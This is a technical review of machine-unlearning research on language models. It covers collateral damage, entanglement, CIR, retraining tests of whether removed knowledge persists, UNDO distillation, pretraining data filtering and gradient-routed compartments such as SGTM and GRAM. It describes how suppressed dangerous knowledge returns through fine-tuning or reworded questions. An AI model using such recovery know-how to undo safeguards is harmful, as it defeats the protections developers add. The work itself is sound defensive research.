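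Ko and colleagues found the second set of questions by training a language model to write them and rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly. They kept the worst cases, removed invalid and overlapping questions, and ended with 75 varied questions for RMU. The unlearned model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of these, although the original model had answered them well. Because the team selected questions that the unlearned model failed, this figure measures how well the search worked, not how often an ordinary user would meet such a failure. The keyword questions provide fairer evidence because their selection didn't depend on the unlearned model's answers.

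Methods related to gradient ascent also left gaps in what the model could answer. Ko and colleagues used three of them to remove 50 harmful examples from a version of Mistral-7B. With the worst method, 75.2% of the model's answers to keyword questions got the lowest grade, while its MMLU score fell by about two points. The mildest method treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid and also trains on retain text. It did not lower the MMLU score, but 31.7% of the keyword answers got the lowest grade.

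The obvious repair is to train the model on the questions it now fails. Ko and colleagues tried two kinds of such training on the LLMU model. The first fully restored the keyword answers, but harmful replies returned in 10% of cases, and a new search found more failures, with 65.5% of the newly found questions getting the lowest grade. After the second, the new search found fewer failures, but the share of harmful replies rose to 90%.

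They then added the failed questions to the retain set and reran the removal from the original model. Over three rounds, the share of keyword answers with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. On newly searched questions, it stayed near 90%. A laboratory could therefore fix every failure it knew about and still have a damaged model.

Ko and colleagues want developers to predict which harmless knowledge is at risk before they remove anything, and *PreUnlearn* (2026) addresses this problem. It groups Wikipedia passages by meaning, builds forget and retain sets from the groups, and examines which forget sets are likely to cause collateral loss. Existing influence formulas, like the one Ruis and colleagues used to trace answers back to documents, score one example at a time and require a lot of computation on large models.

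Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a wrong choice has several possible explanations, as *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out. The model may have lost the knowledge, its ranking of the options may have changed, or it may have lost the ability to write coherent text. In the paper's comparison of 12 removal methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, some methods damaged written answers more than the multiple-choice scores revealed. This matters a great deal for a research model, because its work consists of writing code and plans.

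Researchers still compare newer methods largely by test accuracy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a method that restricts weight changes to directions chosen to spare retained knowledge. On two small models, it produces lower scores than RMU on the dangerous questions and slightly higher scores on MMLU. This improves on the usual trade-off, but the scores do not show what a search like Ko and colleagues' would find.

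### Does shared structure cause the damage?

Many researchers have long suspected that knowledge is difficult to remove because of entanglement, the degree to which two areas of knowledge share internal structure, for example when their features use the same neurons. The idea is plausible but hard to test. Earlier studies kept the model the same and varied the data or the removal method, so something other than entanglement might have explained their results.

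Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They sorted the articles into three groups:

- Forget: biology, about 3.7% of the text.
- Adjacent: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.
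- Retain: everything else, from history to the sciences unrelated to biology.

Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from the rest of the models' knowledge using selective gradient masking, a training method that directs what a model learns from biology articles into a small set of reserved weights. They trained one model without the method and five others with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The method's inventors delete the reserved weights afterwards, but Wybitul and colleagues kept them because they only wanted models with different degrees of entanglement.

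To check that the treatment had worked, they ran 1,024 samples from each group of articles through each model and averaged each sample's final-layer activations. They then compared the resulting clouds of points using three statistical measures, one of which compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between clouds. By all three measures, biology moved further from the other groups as the treatment increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into a more entangled cluster and a less entangled one. As a control, the team compared the adjacent and retain groups, which the treatment was not meant to separate. These also moved apart, but a quarter to a third as much.

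Next, they applied three removal methods to every model. None of the methods used any information about how the models had been trained. The first was weighted gradient ascent, a version of gradient ascent that reduces the push on tokens the model already finds unlikely. The second, weight divergence regularisation, trains on retain text while rewarding distance from the original weights:

*L* = *L*(retain) − *λ* × (root mean square distance from the original weights)

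It relies on the retain text to preserve wanted knowledge while everything else changes. The third method was RMU. They ran each method with four to six settings, repeated each setting with five random starting points, and drew trade-off curves. They stopped a run soon after its forget loss exceeded that of a filtered model.

The table compares the costs at a rise of 0.4 in the forget loss.

| Method | Retain cost: ordinary model compared with the least entangled | Adjacent cost: same comparison |
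|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times as high | no clear order |

Less entangled models generally lost less retained knowledge under all three methods, which is the main evidence that entanglement matters. The strength of that evidence varies by method. For weight divergence, the difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it. RMU damaged retained knowledge about a hundred times less than weight divergence did, so a fourfold reduction in that damage made very little difference. One of the more entangled models, with 20% treatment, also did as well under RMU as the less entangled ones.

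The adjacent subjects were damaged more than the retain group, as expected from the virology scores. Medicine is closer to biology than history is, and none of the methods had any medical text to train on. Under weighted gradient ascent, less entanglement again reduced the damage, but the adjacent subjects were still damaged more than the rest.

The main caveat, which Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could not change entanglement alone. Masking changes the training procedure and may have given the models other properties that reduce the collateral loss from removal. One such property may be localisation, because masking puts biology into known weights as well as separating it from other subjects. They argue from their results, and from indirect evidence in earlier studies, that entanglement is one cause of collateral loss. That seems fair for small models and an encyclopaedia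 subject. How much of the loss entanglement explains in a large research model is unknown, and a laboratory that has already trained its model in the ordinary way is left with an entangled model.

### Forgetting Paris, damaging Madrid

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, describe in more detail what the unwanted and wanted knowledge share. For example, when gradient ascent is used to make "Paris" less likely in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", it weakens the link between France and Paris, but it also weakens the model's knowledge of the word "capital" and its knowledge that an answer should follow "is".

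Researchers compared the weight changes that would erase different facts from a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The change that would erase a fact about Paris in English would also weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. It would weaken more distant facts, such as what salt contains, around 8% as strongly, and the same fact about Paris in Portuguese only 4% as strongly. Removing one English sentence could therefore do more harm to a fact about Spain than to the same fact in another language. These percentages measure the overlap between weight changes, so they predict damage but don't directly measure wrong answers.

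When a program adjusts a layer for one sentence, the effect on another sentence is proportional to the dot product of their activations. In an invented example, a layer has one activation for capitals, one for France and one for Spain. A sentence about the capital of France produces (3, 1, 0), and one about the capital of Spain produces (3, 0, 1). An adjustment based on the France sentence affects that sentence by 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 and the Spain sentence by 3×3 = 9. If the program first removes the shared part and bases the adjustment on (0, 1, 0), the effect on the France sentence falls to 1 and the effect on the Spain sentence falls to zero.

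CIR applies this idea to real networks, where nobody knows in advance what the shared parts are. Sondej and Yang assume that whatever is common to many texts is probably irrelevant to the fact they want to remove. They collect the network's activations on the forget set and compute the mean and the directions of greatest variation. Before each weight update, they subtract the mean and the 24 strongest directions from the activations. They do the same with the backpropagated gradients, but subtract 36 directions. They recompute the directions after each pass through the forget set because the model keeps changing.

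The researchers tested CIR on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, and stopped removing knowledge once the loss on general Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Two established methods lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point within that limit, so the researchers allowed them a rise of 3%. After further training intended to restore the knowledge, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still 80 times larger than the best competing method's for biology and 30 times larger for cybersecurity.

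The ratios are so large partly because the other methods did so badly. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so if CIR did 80 times better, the best of the other methods achieved a lasting reduction of at most 1.25 points. The 30-fold difference in disruption comes from the limits that the team set. But CIR did remove a useful amount of knowledge at a level of disruption at which the other methods achieved almost nothing, which supports both the explanation and the remedy. Disruption is averaged over Wikipedia text, so the limit could miss gaps in knowledge like those Ko and colleagues found.

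The approach has only been tried on a small scale. The final tests covered 112 biology questions and 165 cybersecurity questions, and Sondej and Yang say that real protection would require removing far more facts. The approach also depends on a clean forget set. Sondej and Yang note that existing collections of text are mostly harmless material. For each question, they generated three short sentences with as little harmless content as possible, which they found greatly reduced disruption.

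### Why know-how is the hard case

All these experiments begin with someone deciding what counts as the knowledge to remove. Li and colleagues used research papers and keywords to decide this, and Wybitul and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic labels. Sondej and Yang started from a version of WMDP from which other researchers had already excluded questions that test skills, and kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters. Sondej and Yang's success is therefore evidence about facts that fit in a short sentence.

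Yamashita and colleagues define the boundary of a concept most explicitly. They represent knowledge as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts), and define a concept as all triplets that contain a chosen name. They prompt the model to list triplets about the target, check them against the original model, and apply gradient ascent to the part of each triplet that follows the name. They alternate this with gradient ascent on longer passages that the model generates about the target.

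With this method, Mistral-7B again lost all correct answers about the target, but it kept 69.8% of its correct answers naming other people, compared with 9.3% after gradient ascent alone. It also kept 84.0% of its correct answers about other people's details. A more complete description of what to remove reduced the collateral loss further. When the researchers supplied a list of relations to ask about, the method found 88.0% of the target's known triplets instead of 38.0%, and the model kept 74.2% of its correct answers naming other people and 89.1% of those about their details.

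That is a problem for a laboratory that cannot write such a description. Yamashita and colleagues concede that their definition covers only direct facts about a named thing and may not capture procedural knowledge, which they leave to future work. Part of the learning-rate rule fits the format. The laboratory could write down a few triplets, such as (the rule, takes as input, the size of the model), and remove them. The model might then be unable to describe the rule, but it could still pick good learning rates using procedural knowledge that no list of triplets would include.

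CIR has a different problem with skills, because it protects whatever is common to many texts. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this fails for general tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the tendency may be common. Research skill is probably similar. In the capitals example, the shared first number holds the general ability to answer questions about capitals, and CIR leaves that number alone. If the rule has become part of how the model approaches every training run, filtering out common directions would protect the rule too.

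The retain set is as hard to choose as the forget set. Including ordinary tutorials on learning rates may teach the model the unwanted skill again, as happened with Li and colleagues' specialised retain sets. If the tutorials are left out, the model's ordinary ability to configure a training run may decline, as knowledge of virology did.

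## Does unlearning delete knowledge or only hide it?

Unlearning often fails to remove the unwanted knowledge, which makes the collateral loss harder to accept. Training a model not to give an answer may leave the weights that hold the answer almost unchanged. In suppression, the information is still in the weights but the model no longer produces it when asked. Deletion removes the information from the weights, so no later training or clever question can bring it back.

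### What deletion requires

An early precise statement of the difference comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They consider what the weights would look like if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, the training text would say so, and the trained weights would be slightly different. After a true deletion, the weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

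*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the right answer, *θ* is the trained weights, *U* is the removal method, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Applied to the learning-rate rule, this means that if the laboratory's formula had contained a different constant, nobody could tell from the weights after removal. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess, since a model can often reach a guessable answer from general knowledge that it is supposed to keep.

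Nobody can directly measure how much knowledge remains in a large model after unlearning, and indirect tests have gaps. A model that fails a plain question may answer a reworded one, and testers cannot try every wording. Some researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's activations, but a probe can miss information that is in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes fail on RMU models even though people have gotten those models to answer. Other researchers retrain the model on the unlearned facts and count the steps until it knows them again. That count is hard to interpret because the retraining itself teaches the facts, and researchers have not agreed on how many steps would prove deletion.

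### Retraining on part of the forgotten material

Deeb and Roger avoid the teaching problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others:

1. The tester chooses facts that are independent, so that knowing most of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. The developer applies the removal method to all of them.
3. The tester retrains the model on four fifths of the facts.
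4. The tester asks about the remaining fifth.

The retraining data contains no information about the last fifth. If the model now answers those questions correctly, the answers must already have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid a general tendency not to give them.

Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping or skill-based questions. They divided each set into fifths of 157 questions. They tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and considered only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

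The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the untouched fifth after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the original training, it was at least 88% with every method. Guessing inflates this number a little. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 70%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained about 83% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

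The need to protect other knowledge does not explain why unlearning fails to remove information. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the forgotten material. A laboratory could therefore badly damage its research model without removing the secret.

They also checked the test on birth years invented for random names. After retraining on four fifths of these, a model that had never seen them before scored at most 31.2% on the remaining fifth, so learning the four fifths gave it almost no help with the rest. In another check, they trained the invented facts into the first half of a model's layers and ran the removal method only on the second half, which guaranteed that the facts were still there. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%.

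The results differed for facts that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these facts, which were invented birth years, was below 35% after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers, close to guessing, but it stayed high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. They tried only one such set of facts. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the many unlearning studies that teach a model about invented people and then remove that knowledge, because a laboratory's secrets may have entered the weights much earlier.

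A high recovery rate shows that the information was still there, but a low rate doesn't show that it was gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't uncover the others. The test also doesn't cover skills such as coding, because the tester would need coding exercises that teach nothing about other coding exercises. The learning-rate rule has the same problem, since a few correct learning rates would help any capable model work out the next one. A tester would have to give a filtered model the same retraining and see whether the unlearned model improved faster.

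Later studies also found that good scores on plain questions can mislead. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that forgotten information returned after a small number of fine-tuning steps, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from testing unlearned models with adversarial and multilingual questions. Some newer methods resist relearning for longer. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a method called DareU slowed relearning more than gradient ascent did, but less than training a new model without the data. That experiment retrained the models on the data to be forgotten, so relearning speed means little without the comparison to the model trained without that data.

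### Which facts survive

A laboratory might want to know before it starts which secrets are likely to survive removal. Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to predict this from how a fact connects to other knowledge. They built one map of the Harry Potter novels and another of US senators between 2000 and 2010. Each map links people, places and other things that the source texts mention together. A prompt gets a high score if it names many things close to the central figures on the map:

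score = sum over named things of (times named) × 0.85^(steps from the nearest central figure)

A prompt that names a central character and someone two steps away, once each, would score 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. This score measures connections in the text, whereas Wybitul and colleagues measured the overlap between subjects in the network's activations.

Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights on 2,400 prompts, before and after removal. One method, WHP, trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. The other combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers. Before removal, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between +0.39 and +0.51. After WHP, the correlations weakened but stayed positive, at +0.16 to +0.33. After gradient ascent, they turned negative in every combination of model and subject,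 at −0.14 to −0.25.

Their explanation is that WHP hides an answer but leaves the routes to it intact, so the model can still recall facts it can reach by many routes. Gradient ascent damages the weights behind each fact to be forgotten. Well-connected facts share weights with many of the others, so they are damaged repeatedly.

To test whether connections cause the difference, they reworded prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question, for example by replacing "he" with the person's name. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after rewording.

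| Change to the prompt | After WHP | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a low score | 0.11 to 0.69 | 0.13 to 0.04 |
| Lower a high score | 0.74 to 0.12 | 0.37 to 0.62 |

All four changes are in the predicted direction. But an added name may also act as a clue, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of connections from the effect of hints. Shah and colleagues consider gradient ascent closer to genuine erasure. In their own table, however, the models' share of correct answers rose from 37% to 62% when only the wording changed, so much of that information must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates for a very similar method also suggest that the information remains.

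Shah and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict which prompts would get a correct answer. They held out a fifth of the results for testing and kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. The best model reached an AUC of 0.834, meaning that, given one prompt that got a correct answer and one that did not, it ranked the first higher about 83% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Besides connections, its inputs included the removal method, the language model's size, and the question's subject and style. The data also included models that had not undergone removal, so the figure doesn't isolate what connections add. Predictions transferred only partly from one subject to the other, so a laboratory could use such a model to decide which secrets to check first, but not to certify that any of them had been deleted.

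### Moving the weights further away

It is hard to say exactly what a filtered language model would know. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) therefore used small image classifiers, for which training the filtered model was practical. Their main forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They chose unusual pictures because a filtered model recognises ordinary aeroplanes anyway, whereas it scored just under 50% on the unusual ones.

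Several removal methods brought the original classifier down to about that level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the classifiers a little more on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, while the filtered model's accuracy stayed the same. A common privacy test, which predicts whether a picture was in the training data, had not revealed the problem. For SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, the test was right 51.6% of the time, hardly better than chance.

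The methods that failed had barely moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and found that larger distances generally went with better resistance. They also blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. For SCRUB, every blend performed well, which suggests that the original and unlearned models lie in the same low-loss region. Blends of the original and the filtered model performed badly at intermediate proportions.

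This led to three methods that deliberately move the weights away from their original values. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Distance regularisation rewards distance from the original weights during training, an approach Wybitul and colleagues later used with language models. The third method aims to make the midpoint between the old and new weights perform badly, but it moved the weights less and resisted relearning less well.

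The clearest comparison with a filtered model comes from Imagenette, a set of larger pictures. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Forgotten pictures, after removal | Forgotten pictures, after more training on retained ones | New pictures, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 67.5 | 63.5 | 86.4 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 86.5 |
| Weight distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
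| Distance regularisation | 84.4 | 73.9 | 84.3 |

Distance regularisation ends about 10 points above the filtered model on the forgotten pictures, and weight distortion about 15. Both also lose around two points on new pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues consistently found that the methods that best resisted recovery had the lowest general accuracy.

Removal can be quick. Training the original classifier took about three hours on one graphics card, and the standard removal run of 100 passes through the data took about two and a half, which saves little time over training a filtered model. But on CIFAR-10, weight distortion worked almost as well after a single pass. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures came back to 61.1% after one pass, compared with 58.6% after 100.

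This is less certain to hold for large models. When the team moved from a classifier with 11 million weights to one with 21 million and kept the same settings, distance regularisation stopped resisting recovery. They blame the settings, and they may well be right. But a laboratory with a large language model would have no filtered model against which to check its settings. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) continues work on the idea by repeatedly blending a model's weights with random ones, so that they gradually come to resemble those of an untrained network.

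### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Another response is to abandon the old weights altogether. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment showing that good behaviour doesn't prove deletion. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and a filtered model on English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the filtered model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, which is the best behaviour a removal method could aim for. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had been trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the filtered model, so the first model's old weights still held knowledge of Korean that its outputs didn't show.

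A laboratory has no model trained on filtered data to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Their best removal method trains the teacher to give every token equal probability on the text to be forgotten. This raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by a factor of more than 7,000, and hardly changed the loss on English. They then trained a new network of the same design, the student, on the teacher's outputs. Knowledge that remained in the teacher but no longer showed in its outputs mostly failed to pass to the student, although distillation can carry some hidden traits when the two networks are closely related.

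They repeated this with arithmetic, keeping addition and subtraction while removing multiplication and division. The student again relearned the removed operations much more slowly than its teacher. This is evidence about a skill, which Deeb and Roger's test could not provide. The result depended on the teacher. The teacher unlearned with RMU had only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

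Training a new network costs about as much as training a filtered model. To save compute, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the old network instead of discarding it:

1. Unlearn: suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary removal method.
2. Noise: make a copy, shrink its weights and add random numbers.
3. Distil: train the damaged copy on the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's wanted performance, or until it has been through the original training data once.

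The second step follows the formula

*w*(damaged) = (1 − *α*) × *w*(suppressed) + *α* × *β* × *N*

where *N* is a random number of the kind used to start a new network, *α* sets the amount of damage and *β* the strength of the noise. With *α* = 0.6, *β* = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking. Lee and colleagues likewise found that *α* mattered far more than *β*.

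More damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but the repair longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance to relearning with 60–80% as many training steps. The actual reduction in computation is probably smaller, because each distillation step also has to run the teacher. UNDO also helps a laboratory that can't find every document containing traces of its rule, because it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to sort all of it.

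The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion weights, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. The knowledge became harder to recover, but the model lost an average of 4.88 points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers could apply only mild damage (*α* = 0.25). At 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, the repaired model scored 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing.

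They attribute this to too little repair. They trained on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to train the original model. In the language experiment, an *α* of 0.6 had needed about 35% of the original training data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what they used. A large laboratory could pay for that. Until one does, the claim that UNDO can match a filtered model rests on experiments with networks of 100 and 300 million weights, trained on tasks where the unwanted part was easy to identify, such as Korean text alongside English. A good learning rate would be harder to identify because it looks like any other number in a configuration file.

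### What a refusal leaves in place

Suppose the laboratory trains its research model to refuse every question about the learning-rate rule. This achieves silence, at least until someone finds a wording that gets around the refusal, but not removal, because the formula remains in the weights. The formula might come back even if nobody tries to extract it. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers regained the ability to classify forgotten pictures while training on data they were supposed to keep, and a laboratory that keeps improving its research model will fine-tune it on wanted material many times.

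The model also fails the influence test, because it can still use the formula to set learning rates in the configuration files it writes. Distilling it into a new network would not fix this, because a student trained on those files will copy the choices in them. A refusal also does not prevent rediscovery. Refusing to state an insight therefore satisfies only the first of the four tests.

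## Can knowledge be kept apart if the decision is made before training?

The removal methods described so far start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A laboratory that decides before training can instead leave the material out of the training data, or let the model learn it only in weights set aside for it. Both options have held up better than later removal in experiments on subjects such as virology. Most of the researchers wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from the public, and none of them tested either option on a laboratory's own research methods.

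### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject that is left out of its training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens, and used the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark Li and colleagues had used to test removal. They trained one model on all the documents. For the others, a program first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model had compiled from research papers on the subject.

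The strong filter deleted every document that contained two or more of the terms. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it sent such documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise hazardous text, and deleted only those the classifier flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

The filtered models were as good as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. Without a list of options to choose from, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing subject by fine-tuning on papers about it. The models resisted this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't improve their answers either, although it quickly undid a competing safeguard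 the team had added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be finding good training text, noting that the WMDP data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle is larger for a laboratory's secrets. A thief who has only the weights would need the laboratory's documents to fine-tune on, and having those would make the model unnecessary.

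Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who could read the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included that abstract. Adding the competing safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

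This is a serious gap for weapons knowledge, but it can be useful to a laboratory, because engineers with access could still put the learning-rate rule in the prompt. Wutschitz and colleagues similarly recommended retrieving documents instead of training on them.

The main difficulty is deciding what to filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has a recall of 98% (the share of hazardous documents it catches) but a precision of only 44% (the share of rejected documents that are hazardous). Given 1,000 hazardous documents, it would catch 980 and miss 20, and it would also reject about 1,250 harmless ones.

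Shilov and colleagues link this low precision to the loss of more than 8% of the training data. But the keyword list alone caused that loss, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training. In the last stage, the weak filter also used the classifier, which cut the loss from 9.36% to 4.96%, although many of the documents the classifier rejected were harmless.

### Giving the text its own weights

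Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and other researchers proposed in 2024, lets the model read the sensitive text but controls which weights learn from it. A training step first makes a prediction, in the forward pass, and then finds the slope of the error for every weight, in the backward pass. Gradient routing blocks some of these slopes, depending on the text, so that the model stores what it learns in a chosen part of the network.

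The original version blocks gradients at the activations. This also disturbs the gradient calculation for other weights, and it still lets sensitive text change some weights that should not change. Shilov and colleagues developed a more precise version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), which calculates every gradient normally and then sets some to zero. Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM to vary entanglement.

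Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology. In each layer they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They then treated three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Uses all weights | Sets the slopes of general weights to zero | Reserved only |
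| Labelled as other subjects | Sets reserved weights to zero | Normal | General only |
| Unlabelled | Uses all weights | Normal | Both |

For an article labelled as biology, the update is therefore

*w*(reserved, new) = *w*(reserved, old) − *η* × *g*

*w*(general, new) = *w*(general, old)

The second row of the table prepares the model for the deletion of its reserved weights. If the general weights were never used alone during training, they might come to depend on the reserved ones. When training ends, the engineer sets all the reserved weights to zero, which removes the biology in them.

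The team compared SGTM with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, which is 6% if an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 94% of the compute. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
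|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and its neighbours | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The paper elsewhere gives the last figure as 6%. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the amount of training was fixed, so the filtered models trained on more culture, geography and history instead. SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter did. But planning ahead does not prevent collateral loss, since SGTM still had a large penalty of 38% on medicine and chemistry, compared with only 7% for a model that was never trained on the biology articles.

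The knowledge SGTM removed was hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, which turns activations on unwanted text into noise. It took 92 million after SGTM, the same as after broad filtering and slightly more than the 85 million after narrow filtering.

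SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge might explain some of this resistance. To check, the team stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was as poor as SGTM's. SGTM then did about as well as the narrow filter. Its biology knowledge returned faster at first, which suggests SGTM had removed some of it only superficially.

A laboratory would also want the compartment to work for people who have access to it, and the standard version did badly at this. Even before deletion, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. With more reserved neurons and looser masking, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. This made the compartment more useful but left slightly more biology knowledge in the rest of the model.

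### Why unlabelled text tends to reach the right weights

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. SGTM is less sensitive to such misses. Shilov and colleagues showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove and deliberately leaving some Spanish stories unlabelled.

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. The researchers define leakage as the second number divided by the first, which here is about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. Smaller models had more leakage, but in the largest, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

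Researchers call this effect absorption. The likely mechanism has three stages:

1. Labelled Spanish stories change only the reserved weights, so these weights become the part of the network that predicts Spanish.
2. When an unlabelled Spanish story arrives, the reserved neurons respond strongly, and the update changes their weights most.
3. The reserved weights now predict Spanish better, which leaves less error for the general weights to correct.

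Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They took a trained model, switched off all masking and measured the size of each update relative to the weights it would change. Spanish stories produced much larger updates in the reserved weights than English stories did. But in the general weights, the two languages produced updates of similar size, so size can't fully explain the low leakage. The team suspects that the direction of the updates matters too.

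### Several compartments in one model

SGTM makes one compartment, but a laboratory with many secrets would need several and would want to open them in different combinations. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, present a method for this called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a module, a small group of extra neurons, to every layer. If *h* is the input to these neurons, the combined output is

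output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

The main model had 800 million general weights, plus about 49 million for each module. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. On virology text, the general weights and the virology module made predictions together. Training always updated the module, but updated the general weights only half the time, at random. On general text, a random module was switched on in one batch out of five, so that the general weights would work well with or without it.

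*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers by Anthropic, an AI company that collaborated on the research, simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model reads restricted text. In the 800-million-weight run, restricted text also changed the general weights. Roland and colleagues allow this because the subjects benefit from shared learning, and they measured the downside on a small model trained on children's stories.

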